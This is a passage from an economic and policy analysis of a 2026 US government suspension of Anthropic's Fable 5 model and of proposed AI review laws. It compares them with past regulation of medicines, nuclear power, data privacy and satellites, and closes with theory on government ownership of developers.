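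DeepSeek and Google, which were under no such order, lost more share than Anthropic did. Between the first week and the last, DeepSeek's share fell by 6.8 points and Google's by 3.2. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5 and seems to have drawn customers from several companies, so Anthropic would probably have lost some customers to it even with Fable 5 on sale.

The weekly table also slightly overstates GLM's rise, apparently because it counts only the new model. It shows no traffic for Z.ai in early June, but the study's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total.

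Some of the study's dates are wrong too. It says GLM-5.2 was released one day after the ban, but the order was issued on 12 June and Z.ai released the model on 16 June. It also dates Fable 5's return to 3 July, but Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Z.ai may have hurried its launch to take advantage of Fable 5's absence, but it can't have built a model of that quality in four days.

OpenRouter's traffic is also unrepresentative of the market. In the last week of June, OpenAI had 4.5% of it and the Chinese company Xiaomi had 15.1%, although OpenAI earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Many large customers buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they probably left faster than other customers would have.

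### What the suspension cost in revenue

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion by July.

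Anthropic lost roughly $300 million in revenue during those 18 days, or less than 3% of a quarter's revenue, if Fable 5 would have had the same share of sales in June as it had two months after its launch. At that later point, it made up about 11% of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's products, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Hammond cites. The estimate also assumes annualised revenue of perhaps $55 billion in June. The true loss may be smaller, because many customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, or larger, if the order itself is part of the reason for Fable 5's low share.

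The analysts and investors Hammond cites mostly blame that low share on price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, and older models could do most of what businesses needed. By late August, they considered political uncertainty a secondary factor. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration also hampered adoption. Mowshowitz likewise lists Fable 5's data retention among the reasons for a weak third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, which was weak only by the company's own standards.

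So the terms on which Fable 5 is sold may have cost Anthropic more than its absence did. But customers blamed the government's order for a change Anthropic had already planned, which was to charge subscribers by usage. *Quantitative Analysis* lists this change among the conditions of Fable 5's return and describes an angry reaction online. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* had reported at the launch, before any order, that subscribers would have to pay for usage after 22 June.

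Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an $80.7 billion net loss from the company's share prospectus. This figure could also easily mislead. According to Mowshowitz, the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose. Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

Investors reacted more to the risk of further orders than to the lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts before and after the order. The central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance that Anthropic would go public by then fell from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. FutureSearch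 puts the share pricing at 18 November, about four weeks earlier than its central forecast. These are one forecaster's judgments, but the listing does not seem to have suffered much.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off the market, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the administration wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, and the concern was cybersecurity. Altman publicly complained about the government picking winners and losers, but OpenAI complied and released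 the model more widely in July.

OpenAI's annualised revenue then grew 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, and Hammond attributes much of this to GPT-5.6. OpenAI might have earned the extra money sooner without the preview. But even if the new model brought in the whole increase, about $10 billion a year, each week of waiting cost at most about $200 million. OpenAI also had some luck with its timing, since GPT-5.6 was much cheaper than Fable 5 and arrived just after Anthropic's bad month.

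A week of staged release may cost a developer about as much in sales as a week of shutdown, but it damages the developer's reputation less. The staged release of GPT-5.6 broke no products because nobody had yet built one on it. Fable 5's customers had already been using it for three days when the order came. If the order had come after six months, many more of them would have depended on it.

### Anthropic's own six-week delay

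Developers also hold models back without a government order. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and perhaps for longer if progress by January was inadequate. He spoke of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is more than twice as long as the June suspension. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, six weeks without it would cost the company nearly $800 million in revenue.

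Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, which matters more for development. If the limits slow research by 10%, the company loses about four days of progress in six weeks. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train the next one. Anthropic is therefore accepting some delay in work it considers decisive. According to Mowshowitz, the company describes AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that it will lose to rivals without it.

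A six-week delay imposed by law might be harder for a developer to bear than the delay Anthropic chose. Anthropic decided when to hold the model back, and it can change its mind if a rival pulls ahead. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that the company would not stand by while competitors passed it. Anthropic also hopes that others will follow, and Amodei wants to use "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. Still, the decision weakens the claim that any delay of a few weeks would be ruinous, because Anthropic chose one during a close race.

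### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump had issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It set up the voluntary channel for pre-release review and a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies share software vulnerabilities. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contains the framework of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. He published this on 8 June, and the letter of 12 June was a good example of the discretion he described.

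Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it, which suggests that volunteering for review may not keep a developer out of trouble. The company had worked with several departments as they prepared the executive order, and it had taken part in government testing of unreleased models for nearly two years.

The White House finalised the detailed framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer could still share models with foreign governments.

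Secrecy affects developers unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, while developers of open-source models were largely left out. OpenAI or Google can prepare in advance, but a small developer has to guess what the government will test for, and could fail a review and have to try again. The framework may therefore help the leading American companies stay ahead of their domestic rivals.

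### Review and unpredictability

A 30-day review of every model delays each launch by 30 days. A developer would lose less time to an 18-day shutdown, even if one followed every launch. Measured only in days lost, the improvised approach in June was a smaller setback than an orderly review would have been.

But nobody knew in June that the shutdown would last 18 days. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central forecast for Fable 5's return was 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027. A business deciding whether to build on the model had to allow for seven months without it. With a fixed review deadline, by contrast, the developer can tell customers the launch date, keep the old model on sale and start the review while it finishes other preparations.

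Unpredictability could also make developers more timid, though there is little sign of that so far. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 later that month. A company may still have dropped a riskier project without telling anyone.

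The risk of another sudden shutdown remains. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* finds no public evidence that Anthropic has built a nationality check, and estimates that building one would take several quarters and need help from every company that distributes its models. Without one, a similar order with immediate effect would probably force Anthropic to cut off everyone again.

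An agreed standard for judging such problems would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

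If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same thing. The government might then have asked for a repair instead of a licence. The companies would benefit from a scale that gives low scores, so someone else would have to check their scoring.

Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own legal powers and a range of milder remedies. He expects people to object that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. He answers that in June one company's unvalidated claims already determined what happened to another company's product, and that a permanent body could hardly be more exposed to private influence. This is a good argument against the present arrangement but a weaker defence of the agency, because a captured agency with permanent staff and clear legal powers might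 do harm for much longer than 18 days.

### Approval before release

Three major proposals in Congress would go beyond voluntary review, though none had become law by early December. According to Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the patchwork Londoño complained about would remain.

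Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so for most launches it would probably add little beyond the testing that leading companies already accept. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

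A slow government can delay a release for longer if the developer needs approval than it can under the present review. Under a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, a developer can release its model on the thirty-first day even if the government hasn't finished. A developer that needs approval has to wait for an answer, and a three-month wait would use up three quarters of a four-month lead.

A shortage of examiners could make this much worse. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months, and the regulator needs three months to examine each one and can examine only one of that developer's models at a time. The first model comes out three months late, the second four months late and the third five, and the delay keeps growing by a month with every model. If the regulator could examine several at once, every model would be three months late. Money for examiners may therefore matter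 more to a developer than how strict the tests are.

The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth would slow development on purpose. A limit that slowed American developers by 25% would erase a four-month lead in 16 months if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Placing evaluators inside the company would slow development far less. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators from METR and other organisations much the same access as its employees.

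Requiring approval would remove the unpredictability seen in June only if it replaced the export-control power that the government used then. If Congress leaves that law unchanged, a developer could wait three months for approval and still receive an unexpected letter under it.

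## What regulation did to developers in medicine, nuclear power, data services and satellites

No American frontier developer has yet spent years under a law that requires approval before release, but drug companies and the builders of nuclear plants have, and economists have had decades to measure the effects. Most of their studies find that strict rules slowed companies or reduced their sales. It is less clear that regulated companies fell behind foreign rivals, partly because many of the rules applied to those rivals too.

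### Medicines

From 1938 an American drug company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling unless the agency objected within 60 days. The agency could extend this period by asking for more information, so reviews took about seven months in the late 1950s. Congress tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for frontier AI, recounts that the new law gave the FDA 180 days and let it demand clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. Companies also could no longer sell a new drug without the agency's explicit approval.

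In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs the law had prevented. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To work out what would have happened without the law, he projected forward the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs. That gave about 41 a year, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law.

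Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the savings from keeping useless ones off the market. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) puts his estimate of the net cost at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. He found no drop in the proportion of new drugs that didn't work, so on his account patients got almost nothing in return.

Policymakers gave estimates like this an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a Cato Institute essay. Economists argued over them too, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One weakness is that the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, three years before the law, and a forecast based on market size doesn't account for whatever caused that decline. Peltzman also judged effectiveness partly by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug,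 but doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years.

Economists later used Britain as a comparison, because its controls were looser for most of the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a much smaller effect than the raw figures suggest. According to the Cato Institute, the cost of developing a drug had risen 10 to 20 times by 1976, and development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

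American patients also got new drugs later than Europeans did, a gap critics called the drug lag. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain in the decade after 1962 and found that several times as many new drugs were sold only in Britain as were sold only in the United States.

The lag shrank once the FDA had more reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application, on condition that it met deadlines, and it hired hundreds of people. Approval times fell from about two years to a little over one by the end of the decade, while the standard of evidence stayed much the same. By the 2000s Americans were getting most new drugs before Europeans. The deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed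 their data.

A regulator can move much faster than this when it has to. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first Covid vaccine three weeks after the application, less time than the American government now has to review an AI model. *Peltzman Revisited* calculates that the quick approval of vaccines that year had "unprecedented net benefits".

None of this shows that American drug companies lost ground to foreign ones. The 1962 law was destination-based, so a Swiss company needed the same approval to sell to Americans. One part was origin-based, a ban on exporting drugs from the United States that the FDA had not approved. American companies avoided it by building factories abroad, so the country lost production but the companies kept their foreign sales.

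The law did change which American companies succeeded. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that it sharply reduced the research productivity of small firms but barely affected that of large ones, which gained sales because they had less competition.

### Nuclear power

An American utility needed one permit to start building a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and the regulator could change its requirements in between. A new rule on fire protection or earthquakes might require the utility to tear out newly installed pipes and cables while it paid interest on a plant that earned nothing. The changes became more disruptive after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility spent nearly $6 billion on a reactor that it finished but never ran commercially, because local and state governments refused to take part in evacuation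 plans.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for a 2016 study. They used overnight cost, which leaves out interest. In 2010 dollars, American costs rose from around $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the mid-1960s to between $3,000 and $6,000 for half of the reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. South Korea's costs fell by about half, to a little over $2,000 per kilowatt, between its first reactor in 1971 and those it began in 2008.

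Estimates of how much regulation contributed to the rise in American nuclear plant costs differ widely. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in 1990 that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant. In his calculation, construction time grew from seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, which doubled the final cost, and extra labour and materials doubled it again. This attributes all the delay and extra work to regulation. But some utilities deliberately slowed construction because demand for electricity was not growing as they had expected, and many were building larger plants than anyone had experience with.

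Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the costs item by item in 2020 and attributed less of the increase to regulation. More than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that. But new safety rules also create more work for supervisors, so soft costs can't be cleanly separated from the costs of regulation. Regulation seems to explain a substantial part of the American increase, but probably well short of all of it.

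The Korean comparison also has problems. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, which is a large part of the total for a troubled project, and that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures. In 2012 and 2013 South Korea had to shut down several reactors after investigators found parts with forged safety certificates, so some of the savings may have come from breaking the rules.

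In South Korea, a state-owned utility built reactors under a government regulator, so state control evidently did not in itself make them expensive. The utility built the same few designs repeatedly, often in pairs on one site. The big difference was that Korean builders mostly knew what they would have to build before they started.

### Data services

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, often requires them to ask for consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It is destination-based, meaning that a company must comply if it handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its offices are. Companies do not need official approval before releasing a product. Their costs come from legal work, lower advertising income and the risk of a fine.

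*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the loss included apps that people would have used. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it.

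Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think the study mostly measured a clean-up by Google, which had begun removing outdated and copycat apps from its Play Store. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, in line with an earlier decline.

This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the figure for new ones, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. But Apple cracked down on copycat apps in 2017, so some of that fall may have nothing to do with privacy law.

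*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR. It found that the number of deals a month fell by 26.1% in the EU relative to the United States. Early-stage deals fell by 34%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals by foreign investors fell by 22.2%, against 12.1% for investors from the company's own country. Foreign investors probably found it harder to judge how strictly a European regulator would apply the law.

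*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that it is difficult to find a good control group for a law with worldwide effects. Investors who leave Europe, for example, may put their money into American companies. Suppose each side has 100 deals and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 and the United States 110, so a comparison of the two shows an 18% fall, although Europe lost only 10%. The comparison overstates the damage to Europe, but the 18% is more useful for judging how far one side has fallen behind the other, because a rival's gain counts as well.

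Another worry is that something else went wrong in the European economy in 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, on both continents. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-reliant European industries. An ordinary recession would have hit both kinds of industry, so this is better evidence than the original comparison.

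Still, privacy law explains only a little of Europe's weakness in technology. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts venture investment over the past decade at 0.2% of GDP in Europe and 0.7% in the United States. Even if the law had cut the amount invested by 26% for the whole decade, European investment without the law would have been only 0.27% of GDP.

Johnson's review finds that the law also hurt small firms more than large ones and made the market for data services more concentrated, even though Amazon, Meta and Google received the seven largest fines up to September 2022. A European start-up does most of its business in Europe and has few lawyers, so the same rule can hit it harder than it hits a large American company.

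Jia and colleagues think this puts governments in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country can attract investment by having laxer rules than its neighbours, even if all of them would be better off with strict ones. The same reasoning could apply to AI laws, though investors would gain less from moving a developer if it still had to follow the strict rules to sell to European customers.

### Satellites

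For most of the time since 1976, American export law has treated commercial satellites as weapons. Manufacturers needed a State Department licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to sell one abroad, and often a further agreement before their engineers could discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The government moved satellites to a less strict system in 1996. Two American companies then helped China find out why its rockets had failed, and Congress put satellites back under ITAR from 1999. European companies faced no such rule for satellites without American parts. This is the clearest case here of an origin-based rule.

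The American share of the world satellite manufacturing market fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. An article in Breaking Defense gives a steeper fall, from about 70% to under 30% by 2008, and an industry estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue over ten years. The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts subject to US arms export controls, and its market share doubled to over 20% by 2004, according to The Space Review.

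The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 202 companies and business units to find out how the controls harmed them. From 2003 to 2006 the government turned down less than 1% of licence applications. Companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR, mainly because processing took so long. The average wait for permission to share technical information had grown to over three months. Compliance cost the industry $49 million a year.

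On these figures, sales lost to delays came to about $590 million a year, twelve times the cost of compliance. A study that counted only compliance costs would have missed nearly all of the harm. The companies had an interest in reporting large losses, and they could not easily know why a customer went elsewhere. But even if they exaggerated the losses threefold, the lost sales would still be about four times the cost of compliance. Compliance was a heavier burden for smaller suppliers than for the big manufacturers, as it was for small drug companies.

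Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, disputes the usual story. The American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the rule change, while satellites were still under ITAR. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue counted in the supposedly free period of 1996–98 came from satellites ordered under the old controls. The years of low American share also followed the dot-com collapse, when the American satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt.

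The worldwide slump could lower the American share because it hit American projects especially hard. The Air Force Research Laboratory's own figures support Hoffner on this. The American share of all commercial communications satellites fell by 20% after 1999, but the American share of geosynchronous satellites, the big ones that stay above one spot on the Earth, fell by only 10%. Much of the remaining decline probably came from the low-orbit networks that American companies had been launching by the dozen just before the crash.

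The ITAR-free satellite was not much of a success either. It first launched in April 2005, too late to explain launch revenue in earlier years, and the manufacturer had dropped the product line by 2013. An American investigation found that the most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts.

American makers probably lost some contracts because of the controls, especially from customers who wanted to launch on cheap Chinese rockets. In a 2014 government survey, about a quarter of the companies that answered said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. Only 10% said the controls had changed their research spending, and 2% said they had moved production or research abroad. That looks more like a loss of customers than a slowdown in development. Hoffner's recovery figure is evidence against the claim that an origin-based rule had permanently crippled the industry,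 though the share might have been even higher without the controls.

The security benefit was also doubtful. The Departments of Defense and State (2012) reviewed the list and concluded that two types of satellite on it were not critical to national security. By then Congress had kept them under weapons rules for over a decade, and they did not return to the lighter system until 2014.

### Measuring the effect on innovation directly

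Sales and investment are indirect signs of how fast companies improve their products. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, looks at patents instead. French law allows a better comparison than most, because firms with 45 and 55 employees are much alike except in the rules they face. A firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on other duties.

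The study finds fewer innovating firms just below the threshold. To rule out other explanations, it examines how firms respond when export demand for their products jumps. Firms usually innovate more, but those just below the threshold respond much less, presumably because growth would subject them to the rules.

The economists estimate from this that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. If a frontier developer slowed by the same 5.7% while its rivals did not, a four-month lead would last about 70 months. But the estimate describes a whole economy, in which many firms choose to stay small, and a company with billions in revenue won't limit itself to 49 employees to avoid a rule. The effect is more relevant to a young AI company approaching the $500 million revenue threshold in New York's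 law.

The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that is going to grow past the size at which the rules apply wants a big success to make it worthwhile. An earlier study by Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney, which compared countries with strict and loose employment protection, found less radical innovation under strict protection and no effect on incremental innovation. We therefore can't safely assume that regulation leaves radical innovation unharmed. Aghion and colleagues also point out that they estimated only the costs of the French rules, which could still be worth having if people value job security enough.

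### Rules that lead to inventions

The business economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that a well-designed environmental rule can make companies more innovative and sometimes more profitable. This claim became known as the Porter hypothesis. One of their examples is the electronics company Raytheon, which had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its engineers found a reusable cleaning agent that cut costs and improved the boards.

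Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that same year by asking why a company would need a law to make it look for a better method if that method was profitable. Porter and van der Linde answer that managers have limited time and information, and a rule draws their attention to waste they had overlooked. They add that a country which regulates first gives its companies a head start if other countries later adopt the same rule. Both effects surely occur sometimes, but the two sides disagree about whether they occur often enough to cover the cost of the rules.

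It helps to test the hypothesis in parts. The claim that rules lead to more innovation of the kind they favour does fairly well:

- Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries raised their research spending after their pollution-control costs went up, though they did not clearly produce more patents.
- Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents.
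- After the GDPR, investment in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, while investment in European start-ups as a whole fell.

A 2011 study by Paul Lanoie and colleagues of about 4,200 factories in seven countries found evidence against the bolder claim that regulated companies end up better off. Stricter environmental policy was associated with more environmental research, but the gains from that research did not cover the cost of complying. The study found some support for flexible rules, which set a goal and let the company choose the method.

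AI laws could work the same way. A law requiring strong safeguards would probably produce better classifiers, because developers would assign good people to build them. But those people would no longer be working on the next model, and better safeguards make up for that only if customers pay for them or foreign rivals later need them too. The Californian and New York laws at least have the flexible form that did best in Lanoie's study, since each developer writes its own safety framework.

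### Which industry frontier AI resembles

The table compares the industries on the features that seem to have mattered most. Frontier AI doesn't closely match any one industry, and which it most resembles depends on the kind of control.

| Industry | Whom the rule covered | How fast products change | Who bore the heaviest burden | How predictable approval was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Everyone selling in the US | Years to develop, then sold for a decade or more | Small firms | Poor at first, better once deadlines came with the fees |
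| Nuclear power | Everyone building in the US | About 7 years to build in 1971, about 12 in 1980 | Utilities with unfinished plants | Very poor, because rules changed during construction |
| Data services | Everyone handling EU residents' data | Weeks or months | Small and young firms | No approval needed, but enforcement varied by country |
| Satellites | American makers and parts | At least three years from order to launch | Small suppliers | Usually granted, after an uncertain wait |

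The export controls on satellites are the closest match for the one that shut off Fable 5. Both left foreign rivals free to sell, and both gave customers reason to worry about whether an American supplier would be allowed to deliver. The American recovery under ITAR suggests that a country with better products can survive such a rule, but satellite makers had years to recover. An AI developer would lose customers much sooner, because a programmer can switch to a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon, while a customer who has ordered a satellite can't easily change supplier.

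A law like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, looks more like drug regulation. *Certified Safe* argues that this approach suits AI because frontier models are few and expensive, so a regulator could examine them all. Even an expensive review would add little to the cost of a frontier model, but the delay is a harder problem. A new drug sells for perhaps twelve years before its patent runs out, so a one-year review takes up less than a tenth of the period from application to expiry. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a one-month review takes up a sixth of the model's life.

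Drug companies also know roughly what evidence the FDA wants, because clinical trials are well understood. AI has no equivalent yet. *Certified Safe* lists the need for reliable experiments and a complete set of requirements among the main obstacles to its plan. A regulator still inventing its tests would change them often, and its early years might look more like nuclear regulation in the 1970s than the modern FDA. These changes would do less damage if the developer could fix its existing model, as Anthropic did in less than three weeks by adding a classifier. They would do more if a new rule forced a company to retrain the whole model, which would be comparable to tearing out the pipes in a nuclear plant.

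Of these four industries, only data services change as fast as AI, and they show how much a general rule can discourage young companies even when it has no approval step. Frontier developers are among the richest companies in the world, so a 26% fall in start-up deals is a poor guide to how regulation would affect Google or OpenAI, and the standing duties in Europe and California should burden them much less. It may be a better guide to the effect on companies that would otherwise have challenged them. Nobody can count the rivals that never got started, so a government that watched only its leading developers would see very little harm.

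## What government ownership changes inside an organisation

A regulator can keep a developer's model off the market, but an owner can also decide what the developer builds next, whom it hires and when it drops a project. A government can get some of these powers without buying a company, and a partial stake may give it none of them.

### Stakes, contracts and agencies

A minority stake without control changes little inside a developer. Private shareholders still elect most of the board. Managers still aim for profit, and they can buy chips from any supplier and drop failing projects. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

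But a tiny stake can give a government a lot of power. The U.S. government holds a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, after the Commerce Secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto. An AI developer with a similar shareholder might have trouble closing a data centre it no longer needed.

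A private contractor can also run a state-funded project. At the US nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, the government owns the sites and sets the goals, while most of the staff work for a contractor. The contractor has more freedom over pay and purchasing than a government department, though auditors check its bills. If the project fails, the government can end the contract, and a contractor with other customers will survive.

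A state agency that trains its own models gets its goals from politicians, and those goals may change after an election. Its money comes from a yearly budget that the legislature can pass late. In the United States, a late budget can shut down the government, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025. A shutdown can send the researchers home, which a review before release does not do.

An agency could take even longer to buy computing power. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract 21 months after awarding it, a delay more than five times as long as a four-month lead. Governments can also find it hard to stop failing projects, because a minister who cancels one has to admit a mistake and legislators defend the jobs in their districts.

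### What each owner rewards

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, attribute the difference between a contractor and a government employee to who has to approve a new idea. In their model, a manager runs a service for the government, such as a prison, and can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs that somewhat reduce quality. The contract can't settle in advance what happens to these ideas, because nobody can list every situation that might come up.

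A contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without the government's permission. To get paid for better quality, the contractor must renegotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality, and the government could get part of the gain by putting someone else in charge. If λ is the fraction of the gain that the government can't get without this employee, the employee receives half of that fraction, or λ/2 of the gain.

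Suppose λ is one half and the manager could work out one idea of each kind, each taking $40 worth of effort.

| Idea | Gain to society, before effort | Contractor keeps | Public employee keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement worth $100 more than it costs to provide | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| A saving of $100 that lowers quality by $80 | $20 | $100 | $5 |

The contractor works out both ideas, because each brings in more than $40, and the employee works out neither. After subtracting the cost of the effort, society gains $60 from the improvement and loses $20 from the saving, so it does better with the contractor. If there were no improvement left to find, society would do better with the employee.

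Hart and colleagues therefore favour private firms for designing weapons, where invention matters a great deal and the government can write performance requirements into the contract. They favour public control of the police and the armed forces, partly because a private owner of nuclear weapons could hold the country to ransom. The government could act against that owner only after a clear breach of contract, whereas it can dismiss a general on suspicion alone.

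A frontier developer resembles both the weapons designer and the army in some ways. It depends on invention, which favours private ownership. But it can also save money by skipping safety tests, and nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of such tests into a contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner worries about a chief executive having sole control of something like a nuclear weapon, and Hart and colleagues raise a similar concern about armies. Their model predicts that a state agency would invent less but would also be less likely to save money at the expense of safety.

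In this theory, competition improves a private supplier's incentives as long as customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Programmers can tell whether a model writes good code, so competition should encourage developers to improve it. Competition does much less to protect the victims of cyberattacks carried out with the model, because they aren't the developer's customers.

In theory, government ownership weakens incentives less for brilliant researchers because they are hard to replace. As an employee becomes irreplaceable (λ approaches 1), their share of the value of an improvement rises to one half, the same as a contractor's. In practice, a civil-service pay scale would probably prevent the agency from paying that much.

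### When the state covers the losses

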